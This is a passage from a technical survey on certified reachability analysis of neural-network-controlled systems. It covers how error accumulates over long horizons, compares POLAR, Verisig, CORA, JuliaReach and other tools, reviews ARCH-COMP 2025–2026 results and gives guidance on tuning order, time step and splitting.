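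*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) fits a polynomial to each activation over the whole set inside such a representation. It replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole interval, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [-1, 1] at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. In closed-loop tests with discrete-time plant models, this change alone was enough to prove some cases that had previously come back unknown. It makes no difference when the system's equations are already polynomial, because there is nothing to approximate.

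## Computation against conservatism over long horizons

Every tool adds some error at each control step and carries the earlier error through that step. Over 50 or 500 steps, how it carries the earlier error usually decides whether a proof succeeds.

### A model of accumulated error

Suppose each control step adds an error τ and multiplies the earlier error by a factor L. After K steps the total is

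τ + Lτ + L²τ + … + Lᴷ⁻¹τ = τ(Lᴷ - 1)/(L - 1).

For τ = 10⁻⁶ this gives:

| L | Error after 50 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0·10⁻⁵ | 1.0·10⁻⁵ |
| 1.1 | 1.2·10⁻³ | 0.14 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 830,000 |

Degree truncation, sweeping and the error of approximating each activation function determine τ. Remainder handling mainly affects L. In the toy loop, an inherited error halves at every control step if it stays in the polynomial (L = 0.5) and grows by half if it is kept in a plain interval (L = 1.5). After 50 steps, the error is 2·10⁻⁶ in the first case and about 1,275 in the second.

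Dividing τ by ten divides the final error by ten for any L, but at L = 1.3 the error grows back to its original size within nine more steps. Lowering L from 1.3 to 1.2 divides the 50-step error by 36. When L is below 1, the error never exceeds τ/(1 - L), however long the horizon.

No remainder method can push L below the system's own behaviour. If the closed loop really drives neighbouring trajectories apart, errors grow with them.

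### How a wide set feeds its own growth

The model treats τ as a constant, but τ depends on the width of the set. At order 4, doubling the set's width in every direction multiplies the degree-5 terms by 32. The product rule for Taylor models also contains the term I₁·I₂, which grows with the square of the remainder.

Adding a squared term to the model is enough to show the effect. Let the next error be

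0.9e + 10⁻⁶ + e².

A remainder that starts at 0.09 shrinks at each step until it almost disappears. One that starts at 0.11 takes 19 steps to reach 0.21, then passes 1 at step 26 and 1,000 at step 30. The threshold is near 0.1, where e² equals the tenth of the error that damping removes. A run can therefore appear to be working for most of its length and then fail within a few steps, even though the plant and controller damp small errors.

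Real runs fail in the same abrupt way. In POLAR's evaluation, Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute the first three control steps of the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables. At the fourth step, the remainders of the network's outputs reached 10¹⁵.

Shen and Chou used DiffReach to measure how conservatism changes with the horizon for a quadrotor. They divided the volume of each enclosure by the volume of a densely sampled set and took the median over many runs. For the neural controller, the median ratios were 1.9, 2.2, 3.8 and 3.9 at one to four times the base horizon, and 18.6 at five times. These medians exclude the 42% of runs whose enclosures became infinite.

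Splitting the ranges of the roll, pitch and yaw angles into a total of eight pieces reduced the last ratio to 6.2 and the unstable share to 24%. At twice the base horizon, however, splitting raised the ratio from 2.2 to 3.0. Shen and Chou point out that the medians cover only the runs that stayed finite, so the two medians cover different sets of runs. Splitting probably keeps some of the harder runs finite, and these are then included in its median.

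### Why a coarser setting can take longer

A lower order reduces the computation in each multiplication, but the wider sets it produces can add more computation than it saves, partly because they make the remainder check harder to pass. In the earlier example dx/dt = x², the check returned about 0.375 of the trial remainder. If conservatism had pushed the upper end of the starting states from 1.25 to 3, the factor would be about 1.03, so the check would fail and the tool would have to shorten the time step. A larger factor means more refinement passes even when it is below 1.

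A wider set also makes more ReLU inputs cross zero, which adds error in the network. If the final enclosure is too wide for a proof, the user has to split the initial set and run the whole analysis once per piece.

In POLAR's quadrotor tests at radius 0.1, for example, order 2 with symbolic remainders took longer than order 3.

Wang and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which they connected α,β-CROWN, a tool for bounding network outputs, to Flow* through plain output ranges. On a two-variable problem with a ReLU network, this combination ran for 230 seconds without reaching an answer, while POLAR-Express needed 0.17 seconds on one thread. Because α,β-CROWN itself is quick, Wang and colleagues attribute such long times to the wide sets, which slow the analysis of later control steps.

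### POLAR and POLAR-Express against other tools

POLAR's 2022 conference paper compared it with ReachNN*, Sherlock, Verisig 2.0 and NNV. On a discrete-time version of Mountain Car, POLAR and Verisig 2.0 completed all 150 control steps, while ReachNN* completed 90 and NNV 65. On adaptive cruise control, POLAR took 312 seconds on one core and Verisig 2.0 took 5,045. On attitude control, where a network with three outputs controls the rotation of a rigid body with six state variables, POLAR needed about 200 seconds for 30 steps and Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few. POLAR's largest reported speedup, a factor of 71, was over ReachNN* on a network that neither Sherlock nor Verisig 2.0 could handle. ReachNN* ran out of memory on that problem and had to be run on a different computer.

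Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express, ran a broader comparison for it in 2023. They chose the settings for all the tools themselves, aiming to make the enclosures similar in size and then compare the times. If a tool couldn't handle a problem, they reported the best setting they had found.

A run counted as successful if it proved the property or disproved it. "Unknown" means that the enclosure was too wide for either, and "did not finish" means that the tool or the operating system reported an error. The tests covered 24 small problems (six plants with two to four state variables, each with four networks) and six larger ones. The next table gives five of the larger problems, with POLAR-Express on 12 threads:

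| Problem | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | JuliaReach | CORA | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 150 steps | 3.1 s | 70 s | not run | not run | did not finish |
| Cruise control | 2.8 s | 1,980 s | unknown | 3.7 s | 10 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 46 s | unknown | 37 s | 34 s | did not finish |
| Attitude control | 8.6 s | unknown | 20 s | 1.9 s | 121 s |
| Quadrotor, 50 steps | 529 s | unknown, 1 step | unknown, 25 steps | unknown, 20 steps | did not finish |

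RINO encloses solutions with Taylor series in time with interval coefficients. The sixth problem, a quadrotor that follows a planner, switches between modes. POLAR-Express proved it safe in 13 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 961 seconds to do so.

POLAR-Express settled every problem. On the small problems and the five in the table, CORA settled 25 of the 28 it ran and JuliaReach settled 18 of 28. Verisig 2.0 settled 13 of the 17 problems whose networks it accepts, and NNV settled none. These counts are good evidence that POLAR-Express is robust.

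The claim that it outperforms all existing tools is weaker on speed, because CORA was faster on docking and more than four times as fast on attitude control. The tightness comparison uses plots rather than published widths, and the plots omit JuliaReach and RINO.

The quadrotor result fits the accumulation model best. The tools that failed completed 1, 3, 20 or 25 of the 50 steps, so each could start the problem but could not keep its errors small enough to finish.

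### Bugs, start-up time and settings

Wang and colleagues found that CORA's enclosures for the quadrotor were wide and also wrong, because they did not contain all the simulated trajectories. On B5, both CORA's simulations and its enclosures differed from those of the other tools. CORA's developers confirmed an internal bug, and Wang and colleagues updated the results after fixing it.

JuliaReach's times need a different correction. By default it reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up, but Wang and colleagues timed the first. Its times on the 24 small problems all lie between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds, regardless of the plant or network, so most of that must be fixed start-up time.

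A tool's settings can greatly change its running time. POLAR took 312 seconds on cruise control in the 2022 comparison. Single-threaded POLAR-Express, which is the same program for this tanh network, took 4.5 seconds in 2023 on what appears to be the same task. A different computer can't explain a factor of 69. The developers most likely chose much longer time steps or a lower order the second time. Because one algorithm's time can vary this much, being two or three times faster than another tool means little unless each tool's own experts chose its settings.

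NNV's results support this. One of the small problems, bringing the TORA cart into a target region within ten control steps, is also a task in the yearly ARCH-COMP competition. When Wang and colleagues ran NNV on it with a sigmoid network, the tool returned "unknown" after about ten seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* that NNV completed the proof in 118 seconds, after its developers had split the initial set into 384 pieces.

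### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In ARCH-COMP, tool developers submit their own settings, and the organisers run every tool on the same server but do not rank the tools. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV took part in 2025, and all but NNV returned in 2026. Both years used the same twelve benchmarks. POLAR took part in 2022, but neither it nor Verisig took part in 2025 or 2026, so no recent results on common hardware include them.

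Of the four 2026 tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, and CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. The fourth, immrax, encloses the states in intervals or polytopes, depending on the task, and assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of once per control step. Because this changes the problem, immrax disproves a pendulum property that the other three tools prove.

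Sasaki and colleagues report these times for 2026. "Pieces" are the parts into which the developers split the initial set:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
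| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s, recursive splitting | 135 s, 640 pieces | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s, 25 pieces | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | unknown |

The Taylor model tools do best on the double pendulum, which CORA can't resolve. CROWN-Reach is the fastest on navigation with the standard controller, and JuliaReach is the fastest on cruise control and on TORA with the sigmoid network.

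On the quadrotor, the Taylor model tools are far behind CORA, which proves the property in 33 seconds, about a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time. JuliaReach can prove it only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain directions. POLAR-Express was the only tool to finish this problem in 2023, taking 529 seconds on a much smaller computer, apparently without splitting. CORA's improvement since then probably comes from both newer algorithms and settings chosen by its own developers. POLAR-Express might still be faster than CROWN-Reach here, but nobody has run the two on the same machine in these competitions.

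JuliaReach's settings show that a competitive tool may need only a low polynomial degree. It uses separate orders for time and the initial state. In every 2026 run that Sasaki and colleagues list with its orders, the time order was 3 or 5 and the initial-state order was 1. Its developers varied the error tolerance much more, from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and relied on splitting when a linear dependence on the initial state was not enough.

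The set of solved tasks has hardly changed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues count one more solved instance in 2025 than in 2024, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 results as essentially unchanged. JuliaReach became faster after its developers reorganised its Taylor model libraries, with its time falling from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU network and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. It became slower on a few other tasks, including attitude control, where the time rose from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds. All the controllers are small by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

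### Two tasks that remain open

CartPole has by far the longest horizon. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001 from second 8 to second 10. A proof therefore has to cover 500 control steps. With τ = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1.01, the accumulated error would be 0.014, fourteen times the allowed half-width. To keep the error within that half-width, L would have to stay below about 1.0025, even if the true states took up none of the target region. CORA has proved the property only for an initial set reduced to 40% of its width in each direction. According to both competition reports, the high frequency of control steps is a likely cause of the growing conservatism.

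In the docking task, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. The task is hard to verify even though it lasts only 40 control steps and the plant is linear. Both reports attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only one of its kind in the competition. The range of initial velocities must also contribute, because JuliaReach proves the same property in about seven seconds when they range over ±0.14 instead of ±0.28.

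The initial set leaves almost no room for error. At the set's closest and fastest corner, the spacecraft's speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. Halving the velocities widens this gap from about 0.007 to 0.205, a factor of 28. Wang and colleagues used a smaller network and a different initial set, where the gap was about 0.075, and three tools solved that version over 120 control steps. So the full task is hard at least partly because it leaves so little margin for conservatism. CORA's enclosures also grow out of control, although its simulations look stable.

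### Recent methods: more pieces, low degree

Several recent methods keep the polynomial degree low and spend computing time on splitting instead. In one DiffReach test, Shen and Chou split the input set into eight pieces. The enclosure's volume fell from 91.9 to 27.6, while the time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handles the pieces together. Twenty rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

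DiffReach also gives up some accuracy between steps to save time. Shen and Chou compared it with CROWN on a randomly initialised network that models a plant in discrete time, applying CROWN to all ten time steps jointly. CROWN gave slightly tighter enclosures because it tracks dependence through the whole sequence, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast.

POLAR's control value is a polynomial in the initial state, and only its remainder is a plain interval. Sasaki and colleagues likewise describe a symbolic connection in CROWN-Reach. These published descriptions don't match Shen and Chou's statement that earlier tools such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically pass only intervals between the plant and the network. DiffReach's advantage over these two tools is therefore more in speed and differentiability than in how it connects the plant and the network.

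*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to nonlinear plants with neural controllers, bounding the whole set first and splitting only the parts where the bound is too loose. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds curvature to the bounds on the network and tests them over ten time steps on a six-variable quadrotor with a linear plant model and a tanh controller. The second-order bounds help most on small pieces of the input set, so here a higher order and splitting reinforce each other.

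For controllers that run gradient descent, the effective horizon is longer than the number of control steps. Le and colleagues' runs cover up to 250 gradient updates for the quadcopter and 400 for the cartpole. The gradient formulas differ even more in size. One component of the quadcopter's gradient is a sum of 75 nonlinear terms, while the cartpole's is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. This helps explain why the cartpole took almost five times as long.

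### Choosing the settings together

The user of a Flow*-based tool sets the order, the cutoff threshold, the time step and, where the tool offers it, the length of the list of symbolic remainders. The user can also split the initial set. Changing one of these choices often makes another unsuitable.

At order 4, halving the time step divides the local error in time by about 32. There are then twice as many steps, so the total falls by a factor of about 16. But the number of substitutions also doubles, so in the earlier example with 150 swept terms per substitution, the contribution of swept terms rises from 6·10⁻⁴ to 1.2·10⁻³. A user who shortens the time step should therefore lower the threshold too, or the swept terms may cancel the gain.

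A symbolic list of fixed length also covers less physical time when the time step is shorter. For a plant that rotates by one degree per step, emptying the list every 45 steps multiplies an error by 16 per full turn. If the time step is halved, the plant rotates by half a degree per step, so the same 45-step limit boxes the error twice as often per turn and the factor rises to 72. Keeping it at 16 requires a list twice as long.

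Splitting a variable's range is an alternative to raising the order. Going from order 3 to order 4 multiplies the work of a dense multiplication by 2.25 with two variables, by 6.25 with six and by 16 with twelve. Halving one variable's range only doubles the work, and the two halves can run in parallel. With many variables, a few well-chosen splits therefore often take less computation than one more order, as long as only a few variables cause the conservatism.

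The variables worth splitting are usually those inside nonlinear terms. On the unicycle, JuliaReach's developers split the heading angle, which enters the plant through a sine and a cosine, into seven pieces. They split one position coordinate into only three, although its initial range was five times as wide, and did not split the speed or the other coordinate.

The way the remainder grows shows which setting to change first:

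| Symptom | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| The remainder check fails on a small set | time step too long | shorten the step |
| Large remainder after one control step, and one more order shrinks it | cut terms | raise the order |
| One more order has no effect, but a lower threshold does | swept terms | lower the threshold |
| Growth by a steady factor at every step | wrapping, or lost dependence | lengthen the symbolic list, or use preconditioning |
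| Little growth for many steps, then a sudden explosion | nonlinear terms on a wide set | split the initial set |
| Tiny remainder, slow run | more precision than the proof needs | raise the threshold or lower the order |
| Small remainder, but the enclosure is still too wide | loose range bounds, or a property that is false | split once, and simulate from the corners |

These rules of thumb come from how the methods work, not from a test that varied all the settings together. Two short runs are usually enough to tell the second and third rows apart. Lengthening the list, as in the fourth row, helps only up to a point, because it can't restore dependence that the tool loses when it encloses the network's output in a box.

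Changing the controller sometimes helps when no setting does. The two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP have the same architecture, but the standard one was trained on single points and the robust one on sets of disturbed states. CORA takes 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 for the robust one, a larger speedup than any change of settings in these competitions. Shen and Chou get a similar effect by penalising wide enclosures during training, with only a slight loss of tracking accuracy. As with ReachNN*'s retrained networks, the proof then covers only the new controller.
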